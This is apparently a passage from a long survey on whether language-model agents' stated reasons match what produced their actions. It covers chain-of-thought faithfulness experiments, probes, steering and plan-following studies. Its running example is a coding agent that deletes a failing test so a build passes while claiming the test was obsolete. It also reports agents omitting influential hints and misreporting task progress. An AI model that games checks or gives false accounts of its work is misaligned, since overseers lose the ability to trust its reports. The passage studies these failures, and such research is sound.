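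Changing the note's details helps here too. An agent that simply associated "fax" and "unsupported" with deletion would delete the test even if the note said that faxes would become unsupported next year. An agent that keeps the test in that case is responding to more than those two words. Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that enough finer associations would produce the same behaviour. Perhaps they would, but the programmer wanted to know whether the note's content was guiding the deletion, and it still would be.

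### Good prediction and degrees of agency

Some philosophers would say that searching for hidden beliefs is a mistake. Interpretationists, among whom Goldstein and Levinstein count Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and attributing them to it explains that behaviour best. On this view, if "it wanted the build to pass and thought that deleting the test would do it" predicts the agent's behaviour better than any rival explanation, then the agent acted for that reason.

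This does not mean that everything has desires. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum essay, observes that describing a hammer as wanting to hit nails tells us nothing new about hammers, but claims that talk of beliefs and desires gives the best explanation of language models. *Tools Agents and Sycophantic Things* shows why this is disputable by giving two explanations of why a model invents a book. We can compare the model to a person who has no good answer and doesn't want to admit it, or we can say that training made it favour text resembling what it had seen before. The second explanation also lets us predict that the invented book will have a likely title, author and publisher.

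Interpretationism gives the agent's own statement no special authority. On this view, if an observer can predict the agent better by ignoring its explanation, the observer is right about its reason. If two reasons predict its behavior equally well in every situation, there may be no fact about which one it acted on, as D'Oro allows in the case of Maria and her bicycle.

Whether an artificial agent can have beliefs and desires depends heavily on the theory of what those states are. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), agents built on language models can have them on a wide range of accounts, including those that define beliefs and desires as dispositions to behave and reason in certain ways. But psychofunctionalists define belief by its role in the best scientific theory of human thought, and they may deny that agents built so differently from humans have beliefs.

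Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities rather than something an agent either has or lacks. The capacities, each of which comes in degrees, are representing the world, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva can swim towards light and find somewhere to settle on a reef, but it cannot plan. A robotic vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and start when the floor is dusty. Current AI agents do much more, but people still set most of their final goals, and the agents work out the steps.

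The profile is useful because it separates acting on a consideration from being able to report it. The vacuum cleaner starts because there is dust but can't report that reason, while a language model can say almost anything about why it acted. Chai and Railton treat self-reflection as a further capacity of more sophisticated agents, not one of the basic seven, so an agent could be excellent at planning and still poor at explaining itself. They don't specify how high a profile must be for an agent to count as acting for a reason, and they would probably regard any single threshold as arbitrary.

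### Whose reason it is

The "I" in "I deleted the test because it was obsolete" could refer to several things. The table lists four of them and what would have to be true of each.

| Who acted | What its reason would be | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | A consideration it tends to act on across many runs | How often it deletes tests as the wording and the files vary |
| One running instance | A consideration at work in this run | The text and activations of this run |
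| The character it plays | What such a character would act on | Whether changing the role changes the deletion or only the explanation |
| The whole system | Whatever in the model, memory, tools or instructions selected the test | The records of every part |

The difference between a model and its instances matters for stated reasons, though Gottlieb and colleagues, who mention it, hope that it doesn't matter. A model may usually delete failing tests just to make builds pass, but in this run it would have kept the test if the note had not listed fax export as unsupported. "That's what this model always does" would then be a poor explanation of this deletion.

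The instance that explains an action may not be the one that took it. On a long job, one instance might delete the test and a second might write the final report from a summary. Like a colleague who has read the log, the second instance may give the right reason, but it has no inside knowledge of the decision. It also can't easily make a stated reason true by living up to it, as McGeer describes, unless later instances receive a record of the statement.

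The idea of a character goes back to early work on these systems. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word can infer the beliefs and goals of the sort of agent that probably wrote the text so far, and that this inference affects what the model writes next. If the prompt describes a careful engineer, the model tends to write what a careful engineer would write, and a careful engineer would delete a test only for a respectable reason.

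If the model's picture of the engineer also guided the deletion, the engineer's reason may be why the test was deleted. But if something else produced the deletion and the picture shaped only the report, the reason is true only within a story, like Othello's jealousy, and doesn't explain why the actual file is missing.

Sometimes the action can be attributed only to the whole system, as when a clean-up script or an instruction in the agent's memory selected the test. The programmer then has to ask whether the explanation came from the same part of the system.

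### Checking without deciding whether there is a mind

Most of this can go ahead while philosophers disagree. Friedman and Duede recommend studying what models do across many settings and largely setting aside whether they have mental states. The two suggest varying a model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

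Ward and colleagues' test of guaranteeing an outcome fits this approach. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) illustrates it with a user who is having a heart attack. If GPT-4's advice changes when an ambulance is already on the way, then it intended the user to call one, and nobody has to decide whether GPT-4 was worried. But in their definition, Ward and colleagues assume that the system chooses well based on a model of cause and effect, and they say it is unclear how far this is true of language models.

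A programmer doesn't need a theory of mind to remove the stated reason, change its details, read the order of steps from the log and block the agent's first attempt. Passing just one of these checks means little. A thermostat would pass the first, since it turns on the heating only when the room is cold, but it wouldn't try another way to warm the room if the boiler broke. The more checks an agent passes, the less its behaviour resembles a thermostat's and the more useful it is to speak of its reasons.

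The check on whether the speaker could know the answer is harder to apply to an artificial agent. A programmer can test whether the agent's explanations match what changes its behaviour. But asking whether the agent has Anscombe's knowledge without observation makes sense only if the agent can know things. Distinguishing a lie from a confabulation raises the same problem, because a liar must believe that the stated reason is false. A programmer can therefore report and correct a wrong explanation without being able to say whether the agent lied.

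## Testing the reasoning a language model writes before it acts

A language model often writes a chain of thought before it answers or acts, which is text that reads like someone working through the problem. The coding agent might write that the software no longer supports fax export, that the failing test is therefore obsolete, and that it will delete the test. The agent writes this before deleting the test, so it could have influenced the deletion. A programmer can also edit or replace the text and watch what the agent does next.

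Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the output. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers usually look for unfaithfulness in a model's behaviour because its inner workings are hard to interpret. For example, a model may answer two contradictory questions the same way and give a different argument each time.

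### What the text might be doing

A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. When the model produces the delete command, its input therefore includes the sentence about fax export, which may be a cause of that command. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on models that control machines such as cars, describes this as generating the action through the reasoning rather than alongside it. If someone overwrites "keep in lane" with "turn right" in such a model's reasoning, the model's later steps should change to match.

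Alternatively, the text may be a by-product, written before the action but after the decision. The model might settle on deleting the test as soon as it processes the error message, and then write the kind of text that usually precedes a deletion.

Writing the text might also help the model regardless of the wording. A model does a limited amount of calculation per token, so a longer text lets it do more before it acts. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. If an agent uses its text this way, removing the text might change its actions, but the reasons in the text would not explain them.

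The table shows what each possibility predicts in its pure form.

| Role of the text | Remove the text | Replace it with as many dots | Replace it with reasoning for another action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its content causes the action | Action may change | Action may change | Action changes to match |
| By-product of an earlier decision | Action stays the same | Action stays the same | Action stays the same |
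| Useful computation, wording irrelevant | Action may change | Action stays the same | Action stays the same |

### Planting a hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention hints that influence their answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge, with and without a hint. There were six kinds of hint. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary of the study, describes one as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer and another as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the solution. When a model gave the hinted answer only after seeing the hint, a second model checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude's did in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%.

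A model's answers also vary from run to run, so some switches to the hinted answer would have happened without the hint. Chen and colleagues estimated how many from the switches that no hint could explain. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, *q* the share on which it switched to some other answer that nobody had hinted at, and *n* the number of options. Leaving out the original answer and the hinted one, there are *n* − 2 other options. If chance switches are spread evenly, each option attracts *q*/(*n* − 2) of them, and the share of hinted switches that the hint really produced is

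α = 1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2)*p*)

They divided the raw rate of mentions by α, capping the result at 1. In an invented example, a model switches to the hinted answer on 30% of four-option questions and to a different unhinted answer on 6%. That 6% is split between two options, so chance accounts for 3 of the 30 points. This makes α 0.9, and a raw mention rate of 22.5% becomes 25%. The correction assumes that chance switches favour no particular option, and it can't show which switches happened by chance.

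Results vary widely between models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint and found that the share of relevant chains of thought acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to a user's opinion (53.9%). Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies mean little.

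A text that doesn't mention the hint also isn't necessarily false in what it does say. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They had small models answer each hinted question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of several texts would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance with 16 texts was nearly 90% for one model but below 50% for two others. For hints hidden in formatting or data tags, generating more texts hardly raised the chance.

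The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each text independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 texts would mention it about 89% of the time. Someone judging a particular action has only the text that preceded it, which would probably omit the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava have a better argument. They found that a hint can affect a model's answer through written reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, a hint towards answer B may lead the model to write mostly about facts that favour B, and those sentences may then lead it to choose B. The reasoning does help cause the answer, but it omits the hint that shaped it. The manager who did not notice the influence of an applicant's foreign name left out the same kind of cause.

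In the build case, the programmer's instruction works like a planted hint. If the agent's chain of thought discusses only fax export, but the agent rarely deletes the test unless it is told to make the build pass, then the chain of thought has left out an important influence on the decision. Testing whether the sentences about fax export also influenced the decision requires changing the text.

### Swapping the text

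Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested written reasoning in agents that move files. Each agent had to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked one. A background program occasionally locked or unlocked a file and announced which file it had changed, but not its new state. The agent had to work out which files were locked from the whole history. The two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, could act with or without writing a chain of thought first.

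Without reasoning, 22.8% of the first model's attempts to move or delete a log or report file in the log folder broke a lock, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with reasoning. To find out why reasoning helped, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved situations per model and varied what came immediately before the command. The table gives the share of attempts that broke a lock.

| What came before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
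|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49% | 40% |
| As many dots as the model's reasoning had tokens | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning the model wrote in a different episode | 82% | 40% |
| An accurate table of the files and locks | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

The dots didn't help, so for these models and this task the benefit did not come from extra computation alone. Fluent reasoning about the wrong situation didn't help either. Surprisingly, an accurate table of the locks was much less useful than the model's own reasoning, and the agents often moved files that the table listed as locked. The model's own reasoning seems to have connected the state of the locks to what the agent should do.

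Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. They had each model write its reasoning for both versions, then swapped the reasoning between them. Neither model moved the locked file in any pair when given the reasoning it had written for the locked version. When given its reasoning from the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104.

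These counts are close to those from when the file really was unlocked. With the same reasoning, the models then moved it in 45 and 41 pairs, because an agent often has something else to do first. When only the history changed, at most two pairs differed in whether the agent moved the file. The command therefore depended almost entirely on the written reasoning, even though the model could still see the true history.

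However, when Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked, and left the rest of the finished reasoning alone, the agent's decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan in its reasoning rather than the premise that supported the plan. The premise may still have influenced the decision earlier, by leading the model to write that plan. To check this, the programmer has to edit the premise as soon as the agent has written it and let the agent continue its reasoning from there.

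The results also differed between models. In a second set of pairs, the file's lock switched once before the decision. With the reasoning swapped, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, up from 4, but Qwen3.5-9B moved it in only 12 of 303, up from 7. Qwen3.5-9B seldom moved the file under either text, so swapping the texts could make little difference.

Swapping the reasoning also affected a model's choices in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had to find its way through a grid to a key, a door and a goal. The researchers combined the description of one situation with the beginning of the reasoning the model had written in another, then made it choose a move at that point. The model gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched the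 actual situation 0.13 to 0.17.

A swap shows that the text can control the action, which is not quite the same as showing that it did so in the original run. A model may rely more on an altered step in its text than it did on the original. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) measured this difference on puzzles that required the model to look up a series of invented facts. In one test, they rewrote a step to name a different item. In the other, they left the text unchanged and replaced the model's activations at that step with activations from a run in which the step named the different item. They counted a step as a cause only if the final answer changed to the one the new item implied.

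Rewriting the step changed Qwen3-4B's answer in this way 88.2% of the time, while replacing the activations did so 76.9% of the time. The gap was widest on the easiest puzzles, at about 20 points. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating results from edited text as upper bounds. But replacing activations can miss some of the influence, since the answer changed only 83% of the time even when they replaced the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps much less, and its rate fell from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step ones.

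### Separating the reasoning from the conclusion

A chain of thought usually contains both reasons and a decision, and an agent could follow the decision while ignoring the reasons. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated the two by having language models play Texas Hold'em poker, where players can weigh their chance of winning against the price of staying in. If the pot holds 50 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot becomes 60, so staying in is profitable if the chance of winning is above 10/60, or about 0.167, a figure poker players call the pot odds.

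Agents almost always did what they had decided to do. When they had to write their decision on a separate, labelled line, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The DeepSeek figure covers only the 62% of responses that included the line. Wang also tried inferring the decision from phrases in the free text, such as "best to call", and found apparent mismatch rates of 26% for Claude and 22% for Gemini. Most of these mismatches were errors in reading the text, because it often mentioned several options before choosing one. A programmer who searches an agent's reasoning for its conclusion can make the same mistake.

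To test the earlier step, Wang had the agents write out their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds and a rule before deciding. The rule was to fold if the chance was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the current bet). In one hand, Claude Haiku estimated its chance at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The difference was more than 0.05, so the rule required a raise, but the agent decided to call. It then explained that the hand was too weak to justify raising.

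Claude Haiku misapplied its own rule in this way in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11.3%), and in all but one it was more cautious than the rule required. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied its rule in only 3.1% of decisions. If the agents had been bad at comparing numbers, they should have erred in both directions. In a separate comparison, telling Claude Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate from 13.9% to 6.8%, which suggests that the errors came from a tendency to hedge.

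In the hand with the 0.42 estimate, the rule can't be the agent's reason for calling, although the agent wrote the rule just before deciding and then did what it decided. The remark about a weak hand is a better candidate for the reason, but the agent wrote that after the decision. The build agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it writes that it may only delete tests for unsupported features, notes that the manual lists fax export as supported, concludes that it should delete the fax test, and deletes it. A programmer who checks only whether the deletion matches the conclusion will find nothing wrong.

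### Finding a decision before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for decisions that models had reached before writing anything. They gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. For each model and kind of question, they trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations just before the chain of thought began.

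Each probe's score was how often it ranked a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. Most probes scored above 0.9, but scores were between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles, where writing out the reasoning generally helped the models most. We would expect this if models settle easy questions immediately and work out harder ones as they write.

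A probe could pick up a mere tendency, so Cox and colleagues also tried steering. While a model wrote, they kept pushing its activations in the direction that the probe associated with the opposite answer. The answer often flipped, and more often than when they pushed equally hard in an unrelated direction. One model had correctly judged it implausible that the footballer Lionel Messi shot a free throw. After steering, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and judged the free throw plausible.

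The false premise made the new answer look reasonable, as a person's after-the-fact justification might. In other cases, the model stated the facts correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. For instance, one model stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called it implausible that they were. When another model classified a random sample of 200 flipped answers, it found 47 in which the answer followed from false premises, 40 in which the premises were true but the answer didn't follow, and 108 in which the premises were false and the answer didn't follow from them either. Much of the steering therefore seems to have disrupted the reasoning rather than redirected it.

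The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may partly have pushed the model directly towards the word "yes" or "no". Models also did not always stick to an early decision. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on questions about historical anachronisms, reasoning with a planted error changed between 52% and 78% of answers. These models could answer without the reasoning, but often followed it when it supported a different answer. So even when swapping in different reasoning changes the answer, the original reasoning may still have been a by-product of a decision the model had already made.

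The effect may be weaker in models trained to reason at length before answering. When Cox and colleagues tried the method on gpt-oss-20b, a model of this kind, the probes were considerably less accurate on three of the four tasks, and steering had a negligible effect on all four. Okcu and colleagues used the same model in their grid, and their results suggest that it decides while it writes. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move each time. The move it chose changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the text. When the text also stated a decision, the choice had almost always settled earlier, usually by hundreds of tokens.

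The second half of such a text is therefore weak evidence of what produced the decision, although it can still affect the action. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence declaring that the model's second choice was correct, the model usually switched to it. It switched in 62.5% of cases even when it had given its first choice a probability of at least 0.95. For the build agent, a programmer could interrupt the reasoning before any mention of fax export and make the agent choose between deleting and repairing. If the agent nearly always chooses deletion at that point, the later sentences about fax export probably didn't lead it to that choice.

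### A worked example with the build agent

The following figures are invented. A programmer runs the agent 100 times in each of three versions of the task and counts how often it deletes the failing test:

- 62 times when the software no longer supports the feature and the build has to pass;
- 58 times when the software still supports the feature and the build has to pass;
- 5 times when the software no longer supports the feature but nobody has asked for a passing build.

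Suppose the chain of thought in the first version always gives the feature's removal as the reason for deletion. Comparing the first two versions tests that reason, and comparing the first and third tests the rival reason, that the build had to pass.

Some difference between versions would appear by chance, and the standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* independent runs, the standard error of the difference is

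√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

The standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 0.069, for the stated reason and √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.05 × 0.95/100), or about 0.053, for the rival. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference.

| What changes | Difference in deletions | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
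|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the software supports the feature | 4 points | 6.9 points | −10 to 18 points |
| Whether the build has to pass | 57 points | 5.3 points | 47 to 67 points |

The need for a passing build makes a large difference. The feature's removal may make a modest difference or none, and the programmer would need about 1,200 runs of each version to estimate that difference with a standard error of 2 points. The figures fit an agent that usually deletes the test to make the build pass, whether or not the software still supports the feature. An agent that was clearing out obsolete tests should have deleted this one far more than 5 times when nobody needed the build to pass. If the agent wanted a passing build but refused to delete useful tests, it should have deleted this one far fewer than 58 times when the software still supported the feature.

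The first comparison also depends on the agent having opened the file that records which features the software supports. If it never did, the first two versions looked the same to it, and the 4-point difference is due to chance.

None of this shows why the agent deleted the test in a particular run. Even if the rates are exact, we don't know what each of the 62 deleting runs would have done if the software had still supported the feature. Perhaps 58 would have deleted the test anyway and 4 would not. But the totals would be the same if 42 would have left the test alone and all 38 of the other runs would have deleted it. That pattern is unlikely, but the totals alone don't rule it out. So the feature's removal may have made the difference in as few as 4 of the 62 deletions or as many as 42.

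At most 5 of the 62 deletions would have happened without the need for a passing build, so that need made the difference in at least 57, or 92%. If the programmer knows nothing else about a run, this is a good reason to think the deletion depended on that need. But if the log shows that the agent read about the end of fax support and listed the fax test for removal before the build failed, that run could easily be one of the exceptions. Even where the deletion depended on the need for a passing build, it may also have depended on the feature's removal.

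The programmer can check one run better by restarting the agent just before the deletion, changing the note about fax export, and letting the agent rewrite only the reasoning that depends on that note. Repeating this still shows only how often the agent deletes the test, but in circumstances much closer to the original run. The results can also mislead if either reason alone would have been enough, as with the two reasons for hoovering.

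### Whether to call the text reasoning

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat this text as reasoning at all. In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens". They accept that writing these tokens improves a model's answers, but they object to assuming that the tokens lead to the answer by steps a reader can follow.

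Their main evidence comes from models they trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a standard search algorithm solving it, and the path. Because the records followed a strict format, the researchers could check every step a trained model wrote, and they found that valid steps were only loosely connected to correct paths. They then trained models with records taken from different mazes. These models did about as well as those trained with the right records, or better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed matching and mismatched records, which suggests that a consistent pattern in the records mattered more than a meaningful one.

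Kambhampati and colleagues also report that showing people a model's intermediate tokens made them trust its answers more, whether or not the answers were right. They suggest thinking of the tokens as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. The addition doesn't have to make sense to a person. Kambhampati, speaking to Quanta Magazine, compared the tokens to mumbling to jog one's memory.

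The maze results show that a model can learn to benefit from meaningless text, but meaning may still matter in models trained mostly on human writing. In the file-moving task, dots and reasoning from other episodes did not give the same benefit as the model's own reasoning, and changing what the reasoning recommended changed which files the agent moved. But these were small models doing simple tasks, and other models may differ. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that a reasoning model reasons "like a human would". The success of such models on hard problems does not establish this, because their text could have contributed in some other way.

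Someone judging a stated reason only needs to know whether its content guided the action, whatever the text is called. The experiments suggest that sometimes the content does guide the action. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude research into how the tokens help the model from their argument. They also exclude commands to outside tools, such as the delete command, which must have a meaning outside the model. Their warning applies to readers who skip the tests because they find the text convincing.

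Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a similar warning but aim it at researchers. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, they estimate that 244 treated them as a way to interpret the model. They set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- its steps follow the proper standards of reasoning;
- the conclusion depends on them, so that replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer;
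- it discloses all the relevant causes.

The first condition is too strict for judging why an agent acted. People often act on bad arguments, as Othello did, and a text that accurately set out such an argument would truly explain the action. But Barez and colleagues are right that an error can show that the text doesn't match what the model did. They describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct figure of 13, so the sentence containing 16 can't be how it reached the answer.

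The second condition is useful, but the result depends on which step the researcher replaces. In the file-moving study, replacing the whole text often changed the action, but reversing the statement about the lock almost never did, so that statement does not count as a reason under this condition.

Barez and colleagues say the third condition does not require a chain of thought to list everything that affected the output, a standard few could meet. Their position is therefore closer to Zaman and Srivastava's than the titles of the two papers suggest. The judge has to ask whether knowing about an omitted cause would change their view of the action. An unmentioned instruction to make the build pass would change that view, because it suggests that the agent might also delete tests for features that people still use.

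Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use chains of thought for communication while checking them with experiments that change the text or the model's activations. Such experiments aren't always possible, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw reasoning of their models, according to Quanta Magazine. A programmer who sees only a summary can still change the project files and the instructions and count deletions, but can't replace the reasoning.

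## Testing whether language-model agents keep plans and prepare for failure

A chain of thought covers the moments before one action, but deleting the test may be one of hundreds of actions in a coding agent's run. Before a programmer can check the agent's reason against the order of its steps and its response to a setback, they need to know whether anything in the agent works as a plan and how long it lasts.

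### Looking for a plan before the action

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared inside the model at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line. The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

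The researchers then changed this activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line leading up to "habit" instead. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" into the model's activity on 25 randomly chosen poems, it ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The words before the rhyme changed too. After a first line about moonlight, inserting "green" produced a line about a meadow, while inserting "rabbit" produced one about the path of a lone white rabbit. In the carrot couplet, these interventions changed the final word only when the researchers made them at the line break.

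This is good evidence that the model sometimes picks an end first and then chooses words that lead to it. But each plan covers a single line, and the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, though their tools may have missed some.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for longer plans in gpt-oss-20b. The model received a full grid of open squares and walls, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Probes trained on its activations identified about 70% of the squares correctly. They identified the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the grid's size, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. The model seems to represent roughly where it and the goal are, with little detail about the walls.

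Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves from its activations before and after the agent wrote its reasoning. The table shows how often the whole predicted sequence was correct.

| Moves predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 40% | 54% | 25% |
| The next four | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| The next five | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Reasoning made it easier for the probe to predict the agent's next move but harder to predict later ones. The probe almost never got sequences longer than about eight moves right, so any plan here is faint. The probe might also have worked out some likely moves from the blurred map, although Arghal and colleagues made this harder by having it predict all ten moves at once. They only read the activations, whereas the poetry researchers changed them, so the grid results don't show that the agent used this information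 to choose its moves.

The agent's behaviour was easier to interpret when a locked door blocked the way. It fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key, it collected the key in 67% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in identical grids without a key (71% against 76%).

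Fetching a key looks like preparation for opening a door, so an observer might credit the agent with a plan it didn't have. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with goals because collecting keys is common in games. Before treating a step as preparation, a judge should check whether any later step depended on it.

Conversely, wrong moves can make an agent seem less interested in the goal than it is. Depending on the grid's size, between 42% and 74% of the agent's mistakes would have been correct moves on the map the probe had reconstructed. Some would match by chance, since there are only four possible moves, but others probably came from a wrong picture of the grid.

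### Whether agents keep to a written plan

Coding agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Something therefore keeps them on course through many steps, but it is often not the plan they wrote at the start.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan for each task and then carry it out. The models could see their plans but were not forced to follow them. The tasks included using websites, fixing software and doing simulated household chores. A run counted as keeping to the plan if the agent carried out every checkable step in order, even with other actions in between. The share of runs that did so ranged from 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software problems to 68% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one set of web tasks. The models kept to longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they kept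 to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

This standard is strict, since an agent fails it by skipping one unnecessary step. It is also hard to apply. When two people judged 100 of the household runs, they agreed only modestly better than chance, and the automatic checker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, used a score that gives partial credit. They examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix software bugs, most of them following some version of a plan that the researchers supplied. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The score combines three fractions:

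plan compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases that appear in either the plan or the run, so it falls when the agent adds unplanned phases. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the patch without reproducing the bug or testing the fix has a coverage of 2/4, an order of 2/4 and a fidelity of 1. Its compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

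A high score doesn't show that the plan guided the agent. When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from the instructions, Devstral-small still went through most of the same phases in the same order, presumably because it had learned this routine in training. When they told the model to patch a bug before reproducing it, the model usually still reproduced the bug first.

A low score also doesn't show that the plan had no influence. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least closely of the four models, yet removing the plan substantially reduced the number of bugs it fixed. To find out whether a plan affects what an agent does, a programmer has to remove or change the plan, just as with a stated reason.

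Departing from a plan can also be sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

Agents also misreport their progress, sometimes contradicting what they have already done. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had customer-service agents label each message to the customer with the current stage of the task, then compared the labels with the state of the system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but at most 12% of the time partway through, when most of their wrong labels named a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra was always right partway through but only 48% of the time after finishing, when all its errors described finished work as unfinished. The GPT-6 Astra figures ignore a formatting error that made its labels unreadable to the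 main scoring program.

One agent declared a task complete when the customer's connection ran at 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. Stopping there might mean that the agent was never trying to reach 200, or that it misread the result or forgot the requirement.

### How much of the persistence comes from the software

An agent consists of a language model and a "harness", as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness is ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, tracks the state of the task and calls the model again after each step. An agent may therefore return to its goal after an hour because the harness has put the goal back in the model's prompt.

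*A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes a system that relies on the harness for much of its persistence. The model writes a plan, and the harness stores it, checks the result of each step, and looks for another plan if a step fails. The harness stops when the agent meets its test for success or runs out of attempts. In the paper's example, the test checks only that the agent has recorded a final answer, not that the answer is right. This resembles commitment to a goal, although the programmers wrote the rule for when to give up.

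Lawton and colleagues argue that models need this structure because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete 30 steps without error only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). This calculation assumes that the agent never notices and corrects a mistake, but coding agents can catch and fix mistakes by running tests. Structure also can't make up for a weak model. When built on the small model Qwen3-8B, their agent answered 9.4% of 53 test questions in a single pass, whether or not it started with a library of plans from earlier runs.

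Oota and colleagues measured the harness's contribution more directly by keeping the same model and changing how the software handled the plan. The table gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success on the household tasks.

| How the software handled the plan | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No plan | 44% |
| Plan in the prompt, but not enforced | 48% |
| Fixed plan, enforced without revision | 56% |
| Plan revised after each step when necessary | 63% |
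| Plan split into subgoals for separate workers | 84% |
| Several plans tried and the best result chosen | 92% |

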